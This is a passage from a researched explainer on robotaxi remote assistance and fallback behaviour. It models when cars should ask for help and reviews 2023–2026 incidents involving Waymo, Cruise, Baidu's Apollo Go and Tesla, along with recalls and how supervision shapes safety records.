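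Removing the team therefore makes the service worse, because the fleet takes more risks and blocks more streets. When the chance of error is 1 in 4,000, a car without a team drives on, at an expected cost of 25. When the chance is 1 in 1,000, it stops, at a cost of 50. In either case, asking a team would have cost 1.

The model has assumed so far that the human is always right, which the agent who answered "No" in Austin was not. Let *h* be the chance that a remote worker fails to correct a wrong reading. Asking then costs *W* + *hpC*, so the car should proceed without asking when:

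*p* < *W* / ((1 − *h*)*C*)

If *h* is 2 percent, the threshold moves from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 98,000, which hardly matters. The human's mistakes matter much more when the car is very unsure. At *p* = 0.1, asking one person has an expected loss of 1 + (0.02 × 0.1 × 100,000) = 201, about four times that of staying put. If the car asked two people and moved only when both told it to, the expected loss would fall to about 6, provided that their mistakes were independent. This reduction is the reason to get a second opinion near a school bus.

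A remote worker can also cause a car to abandon a correct reading. If that happens in one request in 10,000 and does the same harm, it adds about 10 to the expected harm of every question. The car should then ask only when the chance of error is above roughly 1 in 8,900. The onboard check would catch some of those mistakes, but asking about everything still wouldn't necessarily be safer.

Waiting also does more harm in some places than in others. A car can stop on a quiet street, but at 65 mph it covers about 145 m in five seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait for an answer may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the question. If *W* rises to 50, the two thresholds are equal, and having a team doesn't change whether the car should proceed.

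### Errors that produce no request

The software has to estimate *p*, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose it mistakes a closed lane for an open one and puts the chance of error at one in a million when the true chance is one in two. It then estimates the expected harm of driving on at 0.1, when it is really 50,000. The car drives on without asking for help, however many people are on duty.

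This is an unnoticed error, and a remote team that waits for requests can't catch it. Someone else has to notice it, such as a safety monitor, a remote worker watching that car continuously, a passenger or a police officer.

There is some evidence that such errors also happen off freeways. A June 2026 CNN analysis, carried by Scripps News, found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous maneuvers, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are uneventful. A collection of incidents can't show how often a typical car errs, and some of these cars may have been following bad advice. But a car that drove into oncoming traffic probably didn't ask for permission first.

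### The freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway incidents are the best documented candidates for errors that cars made without asking for help. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such incidents followed there on April 19. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

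On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be a clear case of an unnoticed error. In the second, a car might have detected the cones but treated a truck coming up behind as the greater danger. Waymo didn't say which explanation applied to which car.

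Elliot Slade was riding through a Bay Area construction zone with his fiancée that week. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighborhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and soon paused freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) quotes the company's defense that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". Waymo didn't limit that figure to freeways, so the figure doesn't show how often the cars handled a freeway closure correctly.

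The incidents also came in clusters, with five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. All the cars run similar software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive may well misread it too. Human drivers make mistakes more independently. But if somebody notices the first driverless car's mistake, the company can keep the others away.

The recall followed on June 17 and covered 3,871 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that it was Waymo's second in just over a month. Between June 16 and June 29, the company installed software that better recognized freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*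 (2026) reported the return of public rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

The remedy gave the remote team a larger role. In its first filing, which NHTSA published in June, Waymo mentioned only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the amended version of July 2, it added that it had enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. It didn't explain what the remote workers could now do or what would alert them. If the alert depends on the car detecting the zone, the change helps a car that detects the zone after entering it, but not one that never detects it. The lower speed at least gives a remote worker more time.

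Critics already doubted Waymo's repairs. The April changes hadn't prevented the May incidents, and Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that this called into question how the company checks that a quick fix works. Koopman also wondered whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system turns sensor data into driving, had made fixes harder to get right. The recall reports don't answer that question.

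### November and the California ban

The June fix didn't solve the problem either. Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September, and its cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding traffic behind their patrol cars so they could clear debris from the road. A Waymo tried to get around the patrol cars and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked it with their vehicles and that it then stayed back with the other traffic.

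A traffic break is a good test of whether a car can interpret what people are doing. There may be no cones or signs, and the lane ahead of the police is empty. Software that classified the patrol cars as slow vehicles might overtake them, and nothing would prompt it to request remote help first. This may be what happened on November 6, but that is a guess.

Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. CBS News reports that the department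 won't consider lifting the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

On November 19 Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over incidents involving closed freeway lanes. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. As of November 30 it was still working on a remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

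Waymo has gone back to supervised driving on freeways, where it is continuing to test with trained specialists behind the wheel. That makes sense, because a person watching the road can stop the car even when its software hasn't detected a problem.

### Did anyone ask a remote worker?

Public sources don't show whether a remote worker advised any of these cars. Neither version of the June recall report covers this, and the news accounts of the November incidents leave it unclear.

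The only direct hint comes from Slade's ride. SFist wrote that a second video showed a remote operator taking over the car before the trouble began. Slade's own account, quoted by Guessing Headlights, was vaguer: "a remote operator or something came on board". Slade said it told the passengers to keep their seat belts on, and that the car then tried to merge, failed, and drove through the cones.

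That sounds at least as much like rider support as remote assistance, and it might have been a recorded message. It isn't good evidence of remote driving, which Waymo has told Markey it doesn't do. But the car may have asked for help, and an agent may have suggested the merge. If so, this was partly a failure of advice, like the one in Austin, and shouldn't be counted as an unnoticed error.

Waymo could show whether a car asked for help in each incident by publishing the request log, with the time of any question and answer. NHTSA has already asked Waymo for similar records about school buses. The cars that failed to recognize a closure most likely sent no request.

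### Flooded streets and a hidden police officer

A car can also notice a hazard and misjudge it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit (in San Antonio, according to Insurance Journal). The water was too deep to cross. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

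The software had detected the danger but chose a poor compromise, so this wasn't strictly an unnoticed error. Slowing down makes sense for many uncertain hazards, because it reduces the harm of hitting something and gives the sensors more time. It helps much less in water deep enough to make the car lose control. In the model's terms, the software may have underestimated *p*, or greatly overestimated how much a lower speed would reduce *C*.

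This seems like an ideal time for the car to have requested help. It was empty, so no passenger was in a hurry, and a person might have recognized the flood at once. Waymo's report doesn't mention any remote worker, and it isn't clear whether the car requested help or, if it did, whether it received bad advice.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive when flooding was more likely on faster roads. On May 6, it filed a recall covering 3,791 automated driving systems while it worked on a final remedy. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist reported. These restrictions mean the car doesn't have to decide whether to enter a flooded road, but they work only if the company knows where the water will be.

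In another case, on May 8, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, cross-traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software for this on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19.

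A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applies when a passing bus hides the officer. The Waymo apparently gave the order too little weight once the officer was out of sight. A better view might have prevented the mistake, as might a rule that the order stands until someone withdraws it. The intersection ahead appeared clear, so little would have prompted the car to request remote help.

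### Calibration and unfamiliar scenes

For a car to ask for help at the right moments, its confidence has to match its accuracy, a property called calibration. If a well-calibrated system is 99 percent confident in each of 10,000 cases, it is wrong in about 100 of them. A robotaxi can be accurate but badly calibrated, so that it rarely makes mistakes but is usually confident when it does.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

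expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of predictions in group *i*, and *N* is the total. Calibration error can hide failures in rare scenes because common scenes far outnumber them. Suppose a car makes a million readings of whether a lane is open, and estimates the chance of error at 1 in 100,000 each time. The estimate is accurate except in 100 cases with an odd pattern of cones, where the car is wrong half the time. The calibration error is then only about 0.005 percentage points, which looks excellent even though the car has driven into 50 construction zones.

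Engineers can test the rare scenes separately, but they need a lot of them. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below 1 in 2,000, they need about 6,000 independent cases without an error. For 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000. No fleet meets 300,000 closures with the same awkward layout, so much of the testing has to happen in simulation, where engineers can test only the layouts they have thought of.

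Another approach is to detect when a scene is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary image classifier assigns each object to one of the categories it was trained on, and it can do so with high confidence even when the object belongs to none of them. Engineers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or measure how much a new scene differs from the training examples.

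These detectors must flag very few harmless scenes. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar and dangerous, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of harmless scenes. It will raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm becomes a request, the remote workers will spend nearly all their time approving harmless scenes, and may be approving out of habit when a dangerous one arrives. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss more dangerous scenes.

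The results on the road in 2025 and 2026 suggest that recognizing the unfamiliar is only part of the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed for a 2025 recall, Waymo attributed collisions with chains and gates to how its system detected the objects or responded to them. In the San Antonio flood, the system detected the hazard but responded wrongly. At the intersection with the hidden officer, an apparently clear road misled the car, though few scenes are more familiar. The freeway and flood reports don't include the software's confidence before each mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much improving its calibration would have helped.

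Checking the car's perception against a separate source of information may be more useful than relying on the same software's confidence estimate. A list of planned closures can alert a car to a construction zone even if it fails to recognize the cones. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify such zones better. Checking against a list could prompt the car to request help when it would otherwise miss its own error, or keep it off the ramp. But this only works if someone planned the closure and entered it correctly, so it wouldn't cover a traffic break to clear debris.

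## What a car does when no help comes

A car may ask for help and not get it because the mobile network has failed or the remote team has too many requests. The car may also have a fault that advice can't fix. In any of these cases, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using what engineers call a minimal risk maneuver.

### From fault to standstill

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. Its computers constantly check the sensors, the brakes and each other. The car can also exchange short messages with a server at regular intervals, and treat its link to the remote team as lost when several in a row fail to arrive. If it waits only half a second for the missing messages, every underpass may set off an alarm, but if it waits a minute, it travels a mile at 60 mph before registering the loss.

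An automated driving system can keep driving after it loses its link to the remote team, but it can't get advice about the next confusing set of cones, and the passenger can't reach rider support. An unanswered request is harder to handle, because the system has already detected a situation where it needs advice.

If the car has to stop, it must choose where. Stopping in its lane is the easiest option for a damaged car. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 65 mph takes about 7 seconds and 106 m. Pulling over also requires a gap in traffic and sensors that can detect it. Driving on to a car park gets the car furthest out of the way, but requires nearly everything on the car to work.

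The best choice depends partly on how long the car will stand there. Let *m* be the expected harm from getting to the stopping place, *r* the expected harm per minute of standing there, and *T* the number of minutes until the car leaves. The total expected harm is:

*m* + *rT*

The numbers below are invented.

| Maneuver | *m* | *r* | 3-minute wait | 30-minute wait | 3-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
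| Stop in the lane | 0 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Pull over | 10 | 0.2 | 11 | 16 | 46 |
| Drive on to a car park | 25 | 0.01 | 25 | 25 | 27 |

Here, stopping in the lane is best only if the car can leave within about five and a half minutes, and driving to the car park is worthwhile only if the wait exceeds about 80 minutes. The car has to choose without knowing the wait, *T*, which depends on how many other cars need help from the same people.

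If the stopped car can't recover by itself or with remote advice, a roadside worker has to fetch it. Police officers and firefighters can also disengage a Waymo's driving system and move the car by hand.

### Is a stopped car a safe car?

A driverless car's usual last resort is to stop, because a stationary car can't run anybody over. But other vehicles can hit it, and it can block people who urgently need to get past.

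At an intersection, a stopped car hides pedestrians from other drivers and blocks traffic in several directions. Moving ten meters farther before stopping would often be better. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 114 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking. If a truck swerves around the stopped car at the last moment, the driver behind the truck won't have that much distance.

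A level crossing is the clearest exception to the rule that a car should stop when it can't handle a situation. A loaded freight train can need more than a mile to stop, so a car that develops a fault on the tracks should get off them if it can still move. Better still, it shouldn't enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

A car that stops outside a fire station may endanger nobody nearby but delay firefighters on their way to a burning house across town, a harm its sensors can't detect. Engineers can mark station exits on the map as places never to stop, but a fire engine might need to use any street. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers on July 8, 2026, about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters or driven into emergency scenes, and called the problem a "functional insufficiency".

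Stopping can also endanger the passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) retells Sherman Watson's account of sitting in a stationary Waymo in San Francisco one night in May when two vandals attacked it. A human driver might have driven off, but for about ten minutes, as the vandals shattered the windshield, Watson couldn't honk the horn or get customer service to move the car.

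### The Cruise crash

The worst known failure of a robotaxi's attempt to stop safely happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

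Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would have been sensible. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software didn't track them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because her body was holding back one of its wheels and the software treated this as a mechanical fault.

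The software pulled over as if *m* in the table were small, when there was a person under the car. A backup brake or spare computer would not have corrected that. The software needed to identify what the car had hit, or at least to register that a pedestrian had been in front of it a moment earlier and that her location was now unknown.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November so that they would stay still after such a crash. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for omitting the dragging from crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

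Staying still is a good rule after a car hits a pedestrian, and it gives a remote worker time to look through the cameras. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it did not move to the curb until a remote agent directed it there. But the rule depends on the software detecting that the car has hit a pedestrian, and it would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway line.

### The San Francisco blackout

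On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation helped cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) described what those cars did in a January 30 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

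Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymos spent some time in the blacked-out area. Signals began to fail as early as noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 PM, Waymo started calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power.

At about 5 PM, the cars began sending far more requests than usual to confirm that they could cross intersections with unlit signals. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo doesn't explain the timing. The sun had set just before 5 PM, and unlit signals may be harder to recognize at night. Holiday traffic may also have been getting worse.

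By then the city was trying to reach the company. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes a 5:46 PM text from Mayor Daniel Lurie telling Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo on Grant Avenue was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo suspended its ride service about nine minutes later. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. At 8:24 PM, Mawakana texted that all the locations the mayor had sent were clear. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

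Over those 11 hours, the fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area. The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside assistance. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic because it includes cars stuck in ordinary jams or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. That is fair, but the 96 percent is also less reassuring than it seems, because it would include a car that blocked an intersection for half an hour and then drove away. The commission asked how long the stops lasted before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

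The percentage does mean there were at most 63 retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections. These may be the same cars. If so, some of them weren't in intersections, because Waymo's retrievals include cars parked out of the way.

### Why the cars waited for confirmation

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software could also send a remote worker a request to confirm that crossing was safe, and the car would then wait for a reply. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo described these checks as part of its "early deployment" and said it was refining them to match its current scale.

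When there are few cars and answers arrive within seconds, such a check does almost no harm. But under the earlier model of when a car should request help, if waiting becomes a hundred times as harmful, the car should request help only when its chance of error is a hundred times as high. The cars apparently kept requesting help as if answers still arrived quickly.

A car that has asked for help also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Cars often resolve a situation themselves before the agent answers, but a dark traffic signal looks the same after two minutes. Instead of continuing to wait, a car could have taken its turn at low speed once the way was clear, or turned right and left the intersection. Either would have carried some risk, but so does standing in the middle of an intersection during a blackout.

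Accounts differ on whether the cars also lost contact with the remote team. CBS News reported that they lost communication when the 5G network failed, and Axios reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Some cars may well have lost their link, but any car whose request joined the backlog must have had a working one when it sent the request. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for its entire fleet and that the system had been overwhelmed.

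Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection and told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without one. That might have helped cars that lost their connection, but not those that were still connected and waiting in line for remote help.

### What Waymo changed, and what the city said

Waymo has made two changes aimed at blackouts. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change matters more because a single human decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. However, the cars need a working link to receive that information, and it only helps with dark signals.

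Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that its rulemaking needed to address. City officials disagreed. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Carroll counted at least four intersections where police had to help, by calling Waymo or a tow truck or by moving cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car by hand, a narrower count that could be consistent with Carroll's.

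One of Carroll's staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Sam Cooper of Waymo took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps and said the company had helped train 1,000 first responders in the city. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, replied that this amounted to training them to do Waymo's roadside work better. Waymo says first responders asked to be able to move its cars, and that it doesn't want them to have to do so by default.

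At the hearing, Mahmood also showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). He told the broadcaster KQED that stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation.

### July 4, 2026

San Francisco's next mass stranding followed the Fourth of July fireworks and didn't involve a power failure. More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront to watch, and the roads jammed when they left. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded Waymos in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo referred to "several vehicles" in the north of the city.

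Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. Some cars then ran out of battery power. An electric car still uses power for its computers and sensors while stationary, so a long delay can leave it unable to move.

A line of Waymos also got stuck behind a disabled one at Lake and Arguello streets, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers farther back slowly realized that the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one by one. The waiting Waymos may have classified the disabled car as traffic that would soon move, which was a reasonable assumption that night. No public account shows whether they requested help.

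Tow trucks then got caught in the same traffic. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. With a wait that long, stopping in the lane is by far the worst choice in the table above.

Mayor Lurie had supported Waymo's expansion, but in mid-July he asked California to make companies prove their cars can cope with such events before deploying them at scale. The proposed requirements include clearing disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, rerouting during emergencies and sharing live data with the city. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported the Super Bowl and World Cup games. That record is evidence that it can handle crowds, but perhaps not that it can handle them when roads close without warning.

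### Wuhan

The largest confirmed stoppage in China took place in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

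FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account of a car that turned a corner and stopped. Its screen displayed a message to stay buckled in because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The car door opened normally, and the passenger got out.

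Other passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says several drivers rear-ended stopped cars.

The cause is still not public. Police called it a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation. 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk maneuver that stopped them where they were. This fits the network message and the simultaneous stops, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it.

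If it is right, the cars behaved as designed, and the design was poor. Stopping in the lane might be tolerable when one car loses its link, but when a hundred cars lose it together, they block the roads while remote workers can't connect to any of them. Someone then has to get through the resulting traffic to recover each car.

Regulators froze new robotaxi permits in April and reviewed the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's service returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard completed in June would require cars' onboard systems to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance, according to 凤凰网科技.

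### Many cars at once

If each of 829 cars independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment, the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 50 million. A company could then reasonably plan for two or three. But a blackout, a fireworks crowd or a server failure affects hundreds of cars within the same few minutes, and because the cars run the same software, they tend to react in the same way. Records of how rarely cars get stuck on ordinary days are therefore almost useless for predicting how many will be stuck during such an event.

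An event that leaves cars needing help often also hinders the people and equipment that would provide it. The blackout cut power to Waymo's facilities as well as the traffic signals, and the July 4 crowds delayed the tow trucks. An earthquake might damage roads and disable the mobile network at the same time, while ambulances need the streets clear.

The order in which cars are rescued also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving one car first, even if its request for help came last. An agent who takes the next request from a shared pool sees one car's problem and can't easily tell that others are stuck behind it, so a person or software has to look at the whole street to decide which car to move first.

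## What a safety record earned with human help can prove

Robotaxi companies usually answer doubts about safety with their crash records, but people helped produce those records. Safety monitors prevented some crashes in supervised cars, and remote workers may have prevented others in driverless ones. The monitors' contribution is easier to calculate.

### How a supervisor changes the record

Let *M* be the average number of miles between a car's serious errors, meaning those that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let *c* be the share of those errors that a supervisor catches. The number of crashes per mile is then:

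(1 − *c*) / *M*

If *M* is 10,000 and *c* is 99 percent, the record shows one crash per million miles. Without the supervisor, the car crashes once every 10,000 miles with the same software, a hundred times as often.

A company can't tell from the crash record alone how big this jump will be. If a car errs once every 500,000 miles and its supervisor catches only half of its errors, it also crashes once per million miles, but removing the supervisor only doubles the crash rate. The company needs to know *M* before it removes the supervisor.

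The value of *c* also changes as the software improves, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. If *M* rises from 10,000 to 100,000 while *c* falls from 99 to 90 percent, the recorded crash rate stays at one per million miles, even though the software has become ten times better.

Companies can also count disengagements, the times a human takes over from the system. Adding these to crashes would give the number of serious errors, and so allow *M* to be calculated, only if every takeover prevented a crash. A good supervisor takes over early, and most of those moments would have ended harmlessly. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done next, but the result depends on how they assume everyone else on the road would have acted. The count also falls if a company tells its supervisors to wait longer or sends its cars to easier streets.

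Tesla's figures show how misleading such a count can be. Fortune (2025) reported that crowd-sourced data in mid-2025 showed a "critical" disengagement about every 340 miles for the software in Tesla's consumer cars. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's monitored robotaxis had about one crash per 57,000 miles up to January 2026. If every critical disengagement had prevented a crash, and the consumer figure applied to the robotaxis, the monitors would have caught 99.4 percent of serious errors, and removing them would have multiplied crashes by about 170.

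Neither assumption is safe. Car owners aren't trained monitors, the robotaxis may have had newer software, and many of those disengagements were surely precautions. Tesla's own count of robotaxi disengagements would be more useful, but the company hasn't disclosed one (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla later removed the monitors, which is a limited test of how the cars perform without them.

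### How Tesla removed its monitors

In June 2025, Tesla began carrying invited customers in Austin in Model Y cars with safety monitors aboard. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) puts the initial fleet at about a dozen. Within weeks, NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of its robotaxis braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two of the 14 crashes reported in the first eight months caused minor injuries. For one of the two, Tesla added the injuries and a hospitalization five months after filing its original report, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

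On January 22, 2026, Tesla started offering some rides with no safety monitor in the car. Other Teslas reportedly followed some of these early cars. If the people following could stop the robotaxi, they were still safety monitors, and the miles were still supervised. They were closer to a roadside recovery crew if they were only there to collect the robotaxi when it got stuck.

Tesla had few unsupervised robotaxis until the summer of 2026. Electrek counted one in March, in *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026), and 14 by June. On August 20, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. James wrote that by early September, most of Tesla's service outside the San Francisco Bay Area also appeared to be running without them.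 California's rules still required a monitor in the Bay Area.

Tesla then put into service a car that a monitor couldn't have driven anyway. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on September 3. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. Some supervision is still possible without those controls. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes a Cybercab that drove into a water-filled pothole in August with a monitor on board.

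### Reconciling Tesla's mileage

The totals that Tesla and journalists have published look inconsistent, mostly because they count different miles.

| Date | Miles | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) | Paid miles, before Tesla removed monitors |
| July 22, 2026 | 380,000 | Miles without monitors |
| September 3, 2026 | Over 1 million | Miles without monitors |
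| October 18, 2026 | 3.11 million | Miles without monitors since January 22 |
| Late October 2026 | 3.3 million | The same count, from a live counter |
| December 2, 2026 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, not defined further |

The July, September and October figures are consistent with a single, fast-growing count, but the December figure probably isn't part of it. To get from 3.3 million to 10 million in about six weeks, the driverless fleet would have had to cover more than a million miles a week, over three times its average between early September and mid-October. A fleet growing this quickly might have managed that. But Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total includes supervised rides or testing, and including them would explain the gap more easily. Until Tesla clarifies this, 3.3 million is the safer number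 to use for unsupervised driving.

The number of monitored miles is also uncertain. Electrek estimated about 500,000 miles by November 2025 from a chart in Tesla's earnings report, while Fortune put the total at about 700,000 paid miles. The rate of one crash per 57,000 miles is therefore only a rough estimate.

### Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report

Tesla published its first Robotaxi Safety Report on October 21. It covers six cities in Texas and Florida, with about two-thirds of the miles driven in Austin. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla estimated that human drivers covering the same distance would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries, 4.1 with airbag deployments, and slightly more than 0.5 with pedestrians or cyclists. About 862,000 of the miles were at night, but only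 113,000 were in rain.

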